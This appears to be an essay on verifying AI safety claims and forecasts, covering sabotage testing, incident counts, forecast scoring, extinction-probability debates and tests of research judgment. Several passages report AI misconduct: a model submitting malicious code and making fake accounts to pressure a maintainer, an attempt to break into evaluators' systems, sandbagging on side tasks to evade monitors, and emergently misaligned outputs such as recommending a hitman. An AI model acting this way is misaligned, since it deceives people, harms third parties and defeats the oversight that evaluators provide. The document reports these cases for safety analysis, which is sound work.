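Anthropic's most important premise is that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence the company would detect. Much of the report then treats the absence of observed sabotage as evidence that there was none. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this premise were false. Mowshowitz doubts that the company would notice, since it found the break-ins only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

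A test could show that this premise is false. The company could ask outsiders to give its models secret side tasks, measure how often the models complete them without alerting the monitors, and say in advance what rate would make it withdraw the verdict. A bad result would be more informative than a good one, because a model could also pass by deliberately underperforming on the side tasks.

### An incident beside the verdict

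When AISI ran its hacking exercise in July 2026, Anthropic's latest full risk report was from February. It rated the misalignment risk "very low" and predated Mythos 5. During the exercise, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

This incident does not refute the February verdict, which concerned only catastrophes. AISI had also tested the model without its normal safeguards. But the incident weakens the case for trusting the model's character, because the model deceived strangers to complete an exercise. Anthropic's August report raised the rating to "low" ten days after AISI disclosed the incident, though the company had not yet reviewed the transcripts. Mowshowitz reads the higher rating as an allowance for uncertainty, since the report's individual claims would have supported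 "very low".

How much an incident counts against a verdict also depends on who explains it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts a critic's complaint about the company's letter to Congress on the earlier break-ins. The letter had blamed a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and Anthropic later backed away from that explanation. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the break-ins and the AISI incident to poor operational security and two alignment problems, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A misconfiguration could not explain the AISI incident, because the testers had deliberately turned on internet access. Companies could avoid some of these arguments by stating beforehand which incidents they would count as alignment failures.

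Near misses are useful because they happen more often than disasters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission runs a programme that estimates how likely each serious reactor malfunction was to have ended in core damage. If a company had twelve near misses in a year, and each had one chance in 1,000 of becoming a catastrophe, the risk for that year would be about 1.2 per cent. A count of zero catastrophes could not give so precise a figure. But reactor engineers can base their estimates on measured failure rates for pumps and valves, while an AI company would mostly have to guess the one in 1,000.

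A near miss can still show which protections worked. AISI describes another test in which a configuration mistake had made the task impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service, and this set off a security alert. No information leaked. AISI could then examine why the model got as far as the outside service and whether the alert would catch a quieter attempt.

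Counts of near misses also need a denominator and a steady level of searching. Anthropic's public tally of break-ins rose from three to four because staff found more transcripts; the fourth incident dated from January. A company that searched less would report a better record. If a company kept its search method the same and published, before each release, how many near misses of each kind it expected per million tasks, outsiders could score those predictions within months.

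## Forecasts: scored predictions and probabilities of extinction

If a company published predictions of its near misses, outsiders could grade them with methods that meteorologists developed decades ago. Graders look at many forecasts together because a single percentage is hard to grade. A 70 per cent chance of rain may be a good forecast even if the day stays dry.

### Calibration and the Brier score

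A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 70 per cent of the events given a 70 per cent chance should happen. Calibration alone takes little knowledge. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning will be almost perfectly calibrated without checking the weather.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also depends on how well a forecaster tells the wet days from the dry ones. For each question, the grader subtracts the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the stated probability *p* and squares the difference. The score is the average over all *N* questions:

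Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose Ana and Ben answer the same ten questions, and five of the events happen. Ben says 50 per cent every time and scores 0.25. Ana gives 80 per cent to five events, four of which happen, and 20 per cent to the other five, one of which happens. Eight of her answers score 0.04 each and the other two score 0.64 each, for an average of 0.16. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but Ana's forecasts are more useful. If Ana had said 99 and 1 per cent instead, the two misses would have scored 0.98 each and her average would have been 0.196.

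The comparison is fair because Ana and Ben answered the same questions. Anyone can get a score near zero by predicting sunrises.

### Twenty questions about one trend

Suppose Ana and Ben predict the results of twenty AI tests at the end of next year. Ana expects fast progress and Ben expects slow progress. Results on different tests tend to rise together, because the same new models take all of them, so one of the two will probably win nearly every question. This would be much weaker evidence of skill than twenty independent wins, because Ana and Ben disagreed only about the speed of progress.

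If the errors on any two questions have an average correlation of ρ, then *n* questions are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty questions are worth 1.9, and a thousand are still worth less than two. Adding more tests of the same models therefore helps very little. A forecaster would do better to predict over several years, in which progress might speed up or stall, and on subjects that do not all depend on the next model.

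### Political experts and the extinction tournament

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which led him to wonder what the word "expert" meant (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Over about two decades, he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics for a living. On average they did little better than guessing, and worse than crude rules such as assuming that current trends would continue. The most famous experts tended to do worse than the obscure ones.

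In later tournaments, Tetlock and colleagues found that some people, whom they called superforecasters, were consistently accurate about world events over a year or so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought superforecasters together with specialists. From June to October 2022, 169 people made predictions on topics from solar power to human extinction and tried to change each other's minds.

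The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the answers to the 38 of the 172 questions that had been settled by 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened on three tests of language models (competition mathematics, exam questions and questions about long texts) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

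| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold standard | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts look much better than the superforecasters in this table, but all four results depended on how fast language models improved. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. People who expect every technology to advance quickly would be right about AI and wrong about hydrogen, so the table may partly reflect general optimism about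 technology.

Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts were both much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But the typical participant, like Tetlock's political experts, did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so an outsider relying on forecasts should prefer a group's median to any one member's opinion.

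### Who underestimated AI

The writer Benjamin Todd scored more recent forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and most of what they expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

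Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 per cent by September. The largest error was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems in September 2026.

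Most of the forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

This is good evidence that forecasters as a whole expected too little progress, but weaker evidence about which group to trust next time, because the misses share a cause. Todd writes that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, and that his own forecasts were often halfway between that trend and the earlier one. Someone who guessed right about that one question would have beaten the others on mathematics, coding and revenue. A group that always expects fast progress will also look skilled until progress slows.

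The choice of predictions matters just as much. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By mid-August it had graded five, and one had come true. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A reader of the ledger would conclude that people expect too much of AI. The ledger also counts a prediction as a miss whether it came true eight months late or not at all, while Todd considers how late it was.

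The same predictions can get different scores depending on how they are averaged. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) grade their own scenario of very rapid AI progress. Their main estimate, which averaged over categories, was that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they predicted. Averaging over individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. Readers can debate which average is right because the scenario included numerical predictions.

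### Forecasts about alignment

Nearly all of these scored predictions are about what AI can do or how much people pay for it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey meant to track a worldview in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capability and then to danger for humanity. Forecasters can check predictions about the surge years before they can check predictions about the danger. Predicting FrontierMath scores accurately does not show that someone can predict whether the same models will deceive their users.

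Alignment researchers made predictions in the early 2020s, mostly in prose. Some now argue that the pessimists of 2022 were too gloomy, because models' good behavior has carried over to new situations fairly well and models still reason in readable English. Others reply that developers supervise these models closely and that the serious problems were always expected to come later. Scoring the original predictions cannot settle this dispute, because few of them included a probability, a date and a way to measure the outcome.

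Researchers could now write alignment predictions that can be scored later. For example, they could predict that the most capable public model at the end of 2027 will falsely report success on more than 5 per cent of a secret set of impossible coding tasks. They could also predict how often auditors will find planted faults, or what an unpublished alignment experiment will show. Repeating these predictions over several generations of models would give alignment forecasters a track record of their own.

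### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that developers will have only one attempt at the AI system that matters, and he has given the impression that AI is virtually certain to kill everyone. Many people take this seriously because he thought about the danger before almost anyone else. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) examines his earlier predictions and argues that people should give his estimate no more weight than other informed researchers' estimates.

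Two of the predictions were specific enough to be proved wrong. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to destroy humanity by default. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI beyond human level, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

The others are harder to grade. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described a small team in a basement writing an AI that would then improve itself and transform the world. Garfinkel considers this overconfident, since progress has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data. That is reasonable, but Yudkowsky gave no date by which the scenario would have failed. Garfinkel also says Yudkowsky suggested that economic output could grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. In the debate, Yudkowsky replied that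 this "doesn't sound right" except perhaps at the very end of the process, after some number of years, so a grader has to decide which version he predicted. Garfinkel also faults Yudkowsky for relying on a mathematical argument that later critics rejected, which judges him by other researchers' opinions instead of an outcome.

Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" and wrote that a fuller survey would give a better impression of Yudkowsky. He later explained that he had used the first examples that came to mind, and conceded that he should have either defended his conclusion about deference more fully or dropped it. He still thought the record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. The two dated failures support that suspicion, especially because the nanotechnology prediction closely resembles the current one about AI. But nobody can calculate an error rate from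 them, because they might be two failures out of three predictions or out of forty.

The alignment researcher Richard Ngo objected that people who do original work will have a mixed record. People who never make large claims have no failures to list, so this kind of grading favours them. Ngo would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence, perhaps by halving his probabilities, and still give his way of thinking considerable weight. Garfinkel answered that someone can have important ideas early without having accurate probabilities.

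Ngo has the better argument for someone who wants ideas to investigate, but another participant pointed out that the probability of extinction can matter enormously to a funder. If AI has a 99.99 per cent chance of killing everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic makes a difference in only one possible future in 10,000, compared with half of them if the chance is 50 per cent.

Forecasting sites face similar disputes over which predictions to count. When a critic called the AI forecasts on Metaculus "near chance", the site, which combines many people's predictions, replied that this was true only of a small subset of its questions. Metaculus could check because it keeps a list of all its questions, while Yudkowsky's critics and defenders have no such list of his predictions.

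### The case against extinction probabilities

Estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity differ widely. In the tournament, the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent by 2100 and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a "concerned" group gave 25 per cent and a group of "skeptics" 0.1 per cent.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore these probabilities of extinction. The court that ruled on Stuart Russell's testimony also excluded them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a forecaster might justify such a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can point to thousands of past accidents, but nothing in the past closely resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers have never seen a giant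 asteroid hit, but they can estimate the risk from many small impacts and the physics that connects size to frequency, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

That leaves personal judgment. A forecaster's good record can be a reason to trust their judgment, but only on questions similar to those they have predicted well. Even an excellent record of predicting elections would be no reason to believe a forecaster who announced that aliens would land next year. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is similarly remote from anything forecasters have shown they can predict.

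They add that no realistic record could show that a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. In their thought experiment, F always states the true probability of an event. G does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, even when the true probability is one in a million. They calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a grader would need about a trillion forecasts from each to be 95 per cent sure that F would have the better Brier score.

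This figure is so large mainly because F and G answer different questions, and chance differences between the questions obscure the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough, of which only about 800 would concern events rarer than 1 per cent. A grader could also look only at the events that G called 1 per cent likely. If 300 independent ones all failed to happen, there would be good reason, by the 3/*n* rule, to suspect that G had exaggerated their probability. The grader would still need hundreds of rare events similar to extinction by AI, and nobody has them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest where they say that extinction by AI is unlike anything in a forecaster's record.

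Their critics reply that decisions need some estimate of the risk. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor make estimates themselves when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Words such as "negligible" and "very unlikely" mean different things to different readers. A government that divides money between asteroids, pandemics and AI is also comparing those risks, even if it doesn't write down numbers.

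Hickman is right that nobody can avoid the judgment, but needing an estimate does not make the available ones reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help across a range of estimates. If a monitoring rule is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 0.05 per cent, the sceptics and the concerned group in Lohn's example should both support it, since both put the risk higher than that. If a ban on some kinds of AI is worthwhile only above 5 per cent, the two groups will disagree, and the government has to decide whose estimate to believe.

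Lohn suggests asking experts separately how strongly the evidence points to a catastrophe, how strongly it points against one, and how much they don't know. One expert might answer 25, 75 and 0 per cent, and another 0.1, 0.3 and 99.6. Both answers imply a probability of 25 per cent, because each expert sees three times as much evidence against a catastrophe as for it. But the second expert reports almost complete ignorance. A policymaker learns more from the three numbers than from a single probability, though neither answer is easier to check.

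### Seed questions and Cooke's classical model

When organisers cannot check an expert's answer to the question they care about, they can check the expert's answers to other questions. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert judgment, built a method called the classical model on this idea, and analysts have used it to study volcanoes, food-borne disease and melting ice sheets. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes how the method works.

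The experts answer the target questions and some seed questions, whose answers the organisers know but the experts do not. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think the truth has a 5 per cent chance of being below the low value, a 50 per cent chance of being below the middle one and a 95 per cent chance of being below the high one. These values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain the truth 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time.

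With 20 seed questions, the organisers therefore expect counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1. Suppose Cleo's counts are 1, 8, 10 and 1. Dan's are 3, 7, 7 and 3, so six truths fell outside the ranges that should have missed only two. The organisers measure the mismatch with

*T* = 2 Σ *n* ln(*n*/*e*)

where *n* is the actual count in a bin, *e* is the expected count and the sum runs over the four bins. *T* is 0.22 for Cleo and 6.15 for Dan. They then use a standard statistical distribution (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom) to find how often a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. That probability is the calibration score, which is 0.97 for Cleo and 0.10 for Dan.

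An expert could get a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the organisers also give an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Suppose Dan's ranges are narrower, and he scores 2 while Cleo scores 1. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.97 for Cleo and 0.21 for Dan, or weights of 82 and 18 per cent. If Cleo then gives an event a 10 per cent chance and Dan gives it 40, the weighted forecast is about 15 per cent, where a simple average would be 25. The organisers can also drop experts whose calibration score is too low.

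Experts often need this kind of check. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate. Cooke writes in the magazine *Resources* that good expert forecasting does not correlate with citations or status.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that testing performance weighting on the seed questions that set the weights does not show that the weights work for other questions. In an earlier set of 45 studies, performance weighting beat equal weighting 44 times when tested this way. A fairer test sets the weights with some of the seed questions and scores the combined forecast on the rest. Across 33 later studies, performance weighting won 32 times when tested on the same seeds that set the weights, and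 26 times when analysts set the weights with 80 per cent of the seeds and tested on the rest. It won the fairer test because it gave narrower ranges, although the equally weighted forecasts were better calibrated.

Much of the benefit may come simply from asking experts for ranges. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021) analysed the answers of 530 experts to 580 seed questions. Compared with combining the experts' middle values, combining their full ranges with equal weights improved the predictions by 46 per cent, and adding performance weights raised the improvement to 65 per cent.

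The method also depends on having enough independent seed questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites critics who think ten are too few to show whether an expert is calibrated. Calleo estimates that in three social science studies, 18 to 21 related seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. By Calleo's formula, if every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions carries more information than about 15 independent ones. Seed questions about AI would have this problem because many of them depend on the pace of AI progress.

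Organisers could still use seed questions to weight forecasts of next year's test results or of how many planted faults an audit will find, but they would have trouble finding suitable ones for extinction. An ice specialist's seed questions are usually about ice, often from the same set of measurements as the target question, whereas nobody has data on past encounters between humans and smarter machines.

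### Predicting what others will predict

The tournament's organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay people for good extinction forecasts, so they rewarded participants for predicting what others would forecast. Supporters of this method, called reciprocal scoring, argue that if careful work brings everyone closer to the truth, the best way to predict other careful people's forecasts is to look for the truth yourself. In a test on the effects of Covid-19 policies, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

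Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this works where evidence is scarce. If a participant believes the risk is 0.1 per cent but expects the others to say 3 per cent, the best-paid answer is 3 per cent. Now that the tournament's medians are public, future participants can start from those and adjust slightly, so the estimates would converge even if nobody had learned anything about AI. People can also confuse a prediction of others' answers with a belief about the world. Readers of *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a panel of AI experts, found an error involving a question with this framing, and the Institute revised the report.

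### Questions that divide the worried from the unworried

In August 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a case study on AI risk that used "conditional trees", a method for finding informative near-term questions. A question is useful if it resolves soon, if worried and unworried people answer it differently, and if its answer would change how likely they think extinction is.

Suppose two forecasters estimate the chance that, by 2030, an AI system will copy itself onto outside computers and avoid shutdown for a month. The worried forecaster, who puts the chance of extinction at 25 per cent, says 50 per cent. The sceptic, who puts extinction at 0.1 per cent, says 5 per cent. If it happens, the result favours the worried forecaster's understanding of AI by 10 to 1. If it doesn't, the result favours the sceptic's by 1.9 to 1 (0.95 divided by 0.5).

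Their extinction estimates may move much less. Suppose the worried forecaster's estimate would be 30 per cent if it happened and 20 per cent if it didn't, and the sceptic's would be 1 per cent and 0.05 per cent. They would still be at least 19 percentage points apart either way. The Institute found something similar when it brought the two sides together. Hickman, who used to work there, reports that much of the disagreement came from fundamental differences in worldview.

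Answers to such questions can also expose inconsistent estimates before anything happens. Hickman imagines someone who puts the probability of extinction at one in a million and gives a 1 per cent chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. After such an attack, this person would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers cannot all be right, because a 1 per cent chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk alone implies a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the person's total estimate. A policymaker could ask experts for numbers like these and check the arithmetic the same day, although consistent estimates can still be wrong.

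### Whether skill on near questions carries over

Seed questions and dividing questions help with extinction estimates only if people who forecast the near future well also forecast the distant future well. In an early test of this, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants did not share a distinctive view of extinction that an outsider could adopt.

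This does not show that short-term forecasting skill fails to carry over to long-term questions. The participants were about equally accurate, so any correlation between accuracy and their other forecasts would have been hard to detect, and many of the questions were unrelated to AI. Even a strong correlation would only have shown what accurate short-term forecasters believe about 2100, and those beliefs could still be wrong.

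Data on longer forecasts are only slightly more helpful. niplav, a blogger who analysed predictions on Metaculus and another site, found almost no correlation between accuracy and how far ahead people were predicting, but this may be because people ask easier questions about the distant future. Predictions made long before the answer was known were generally less accurate than later ones. The AI researchers who chose 2054 for a major mathematical breakthrough were also experts predicting their own field, and they were wrong by almost three decades.

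Extinction estimates also require forecasters to predict technology that does not yet exist. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, notes that a trend in deaths caused by today's AI would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction but would describe the wrong technology. Good forecasters do well partly by finding similar past cases and adjusting from them, and they would have no such cases here.

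The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. If the people who did best on the first 38 questions also do best on those, that will be some evidence that forecasting skill lasts for about eight years, but the extinction estimates extend to 2100.

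## Research judgment: agreement with experts or results of experiments

A funder who picks one research proposal over another is also making a forecast. Researchers often use "taste" to mean skill at choosing which projects to pursue and predicting how experiments will turn out. Carrying out every proposal is expensive, so some tests of research judgment measure only whether a person's choices match those of other experts. This comparison costs much less, but it doesn't show whose choices were right.

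### Agreement with experienced researchers

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests how well AI models judge AI safety proposals. The model sees two proposals and predicts which one an experienced researcher preferred. To build the test, Baig, Joren and Benton first had to find out how much experienced researchers agree with each other.

Claude Opus 4.6 worked backwards from 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic to questions that might have prompted them. It then wrote 135 new proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. For each proposal, four of them gave scores alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

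The test includes a pair of proposals only if one researcher scored them at least two points apart and reported strong confidence in both scores after the discussion. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

One researcher's preference matched another's 53 per cent of the time before the discussion, little better than chance, and 49 per cent after it. Agreement improved only among strongly confident judgments, from 59 to 68 per cent, and with 76 such comparisons before and 65 after, chance could easily produce a gap of nine points. Much of the rise from 53 per cent for all judgments before the discussion to 68 per cent for strongly confident ones after it therefore came from selecting the confident judgments, which made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons after the discussion.

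Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would get 77 per cent of the 92 pairs right. They took a score for each proposal from a randomly chosen researcher in the other discussion pair and checked which proposal scored higher. The figure is therefore roughly how often two researchers, each scoring one proposal, would reproduce a third researcher's confident preference. For 50 of the pairs, another researcher had scored both proposals, and those scores matched the preference 83 per cent of the time. Both figures apply only to pairs that somebody found easy to separate. For two proposals taken at random from the same question, a funder can expect a second expert to agree about half the time.

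The raters also had only about ten minutes per proposal, with 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them. A funder deciding whether to pay four months of somebody's salary would take longer. More time would probably have raised agreement, since transcripts of the discussions show that 17 per cent of the disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal. But another 23 per cent came from different expectations about facts that an experiment could settle, such as how well a technique would generalise. A further 21 per cent came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility, which an experiment could not settle.

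AI models scored between about 41 and 60 per cent. Only the best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, did better than chance, and only by a narrow margin. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

One cause was that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although they had the same rubric as the raters, with an instruction not to dwell on this. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 got 69 per cent of the 74 pairs from different questions right, which implies that it got fewer than a third of the other 18 right. The comparison with humans is also a little unfair, because the humans gave their scores after a discussion and the models answered alone.

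A larger problem is that nobody carried out any of the proposals, so there are no results to check the judgments against. If two researchers agree on 77 per cent of pairs, they are either both right or both wrong on each of those pairs, and exactly one of them is right on each of the rest. Their average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 11.5 per cent, if they are always wrong when they agree, to 88.5 per cent, if they are always right when they agree. Researchers who trained in the same programmes and read the same papers could easily share a mistake.

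### Agreement without accuracy

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, compared experts' predictions with experimental results. They collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. The winning idea was the one that did better on more of the tests in the paper. They asked 25 researchers who specialise in language models to predict the winners of 45 pairs. Five researchers who knew the topic judged each pair, and alignment was one of the topics.

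A majority vote of the five experts picked the winner in 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9 per cent). Individual experts still agreed with the majority 75.1 per cent of the time, about as often as reviewers at a leading AI conference agree on whether to accept a paper.

That 75 per cent agreement is only slightly above chance. Each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69 per cent of the time. The experts were also right no more often than coin tosses would have been.

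Forty-five pairs are too few to show that experts have no skill, because the result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35 to 63 per cent. The experts spent only nine minutes on each judgment, and Wen and colleagues describe the 45 pairs as a challenging subset. The answers used to score the experts are also imperfect, because they come from papers whose authors usually hoped that one of the two ideas would win. The experts' one identifiable weakness was favouring mathematically complicated ideas that turned out not to work.

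A version of GPT-4.1 trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, and able to look up older papers, got 64.4 per cent of the 45 pairs right and 77 per cent of a full test set of 1,585 pairs. Without that training, the same model was close to chance.

Two studies from October 2026 tested newer models on experiments that the researchers ran themselves. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs and then predict how much each would change the program's score. The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82 per cent of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes. All five models underestimated large effects. When a change moved the score by two standard deviations, even Opus 5.5 predicted a move of only about 1.2.

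The 82 per cent probably overstates how well the models judge ideas, because the organisers had asked that half of the ideas make the score worse. Spotting such an idea may be easier than telling a good idea from a slightly better one, which funders have to do.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, used records of 2,653 experiments in nine settings to measure how well a model's ranking of untried changes matched the true ranking, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Showing the model earlier results from the same setting raised the average match from 0.51 to 0.77. In one setting they compared 13 models, and the weakest model with earlier results did better than the strongest without them. In that setting, making a model reason for longer raised its match only from 0.61 to 0.65, while showing it earlier results raised it to 0.89.

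These two studies tested only AI models, but the result from Wang and colleagues suggests that it is useful to ask human experts how many results of similar experiments they have seen. An expert who has seen how fifty attempts to detect deception turned out has had a chance to learn which kinds fail, a chance that reading proposals alone does not provide.

### Scoring a whole series of experiments

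Researchers usually choose each experiment using what they learned from earlier ones, rather than relying on a single prediction. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this part of research judgment with eight tasks, which include choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The person or model being tested decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. A separate AI agent, the same for everyone, writes the code, so that programming skill isn't mistaken for judgment. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip used to train AI.

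The 24 recruited experts had experience at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. A model's *compute multiplier* is the computing time the best expert attempt needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. The expert and the model rarely finish with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower of their two final scores.

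Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It was probably more efficient than the best expert attempts, but the advantage could be slight or more than fourfold. The interval is wide mainly because there were only eight tasks and the results differed so much between them.

Claude Opus 5 roughly matched the best experts on four of these tasks, with a multiplier of 1.12, although it had scored near chance on TASTE. It may be good at choosing its next experiment but bad at choosing between whole projects, or the TASTE raters may have been wrong. Nobody can tell which without results for the TASTE proposals.

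TasteVal covers only problems with fast feedback. Scoring a solution usually takes less than ten minutes, so a researcher can correct a poor guess the same afternoon. Jaffe and Sherburn also ran versions of four tasks without telling the model how they would score its work. On these versions, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with only four tasks, and the experts used for comparison had worked with full feedback. Still, much alignment research offers even less feedback than these harder versions did.

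The experts kept one advantage over Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. None of the 540 solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, so the test is weak evidence about who would have the next original idea. It also doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on, because the organisers had already set the problem.

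### A result that alignment researchers did not expect

The best-known test of whether alignment researchers can foresee a result came about by accident. Jan Betley and colleagues had trained a model to write insecure code, and the model then described itself as misaligned, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). Betley's wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, suggested asking it for a napalm recipe. The model refused to give one, but when the researchers asked it what to do when bored, it suggested taking expired medication.

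In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw the user had not asked for. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as recommending a hitman to a user tired of her husband and declaring that AI should enslave humans. On a chosen set of questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

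Betley and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Training on number sequences with unpleasant associations, such as 666, did produce it. They suggest that the model responds to the apparent intention behind the answers and not just their content.

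Before publishing the emergent misalignment result, Owain Evans's team surveyed researchers who did not know about it. The survey hid the real experiments and outcomes in a long list of possible ones and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans, who supervised the project, calls this a "little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. It can show that the finding was not common knowledge, but it can't be used to estimate what share of the field would have foreseen it.

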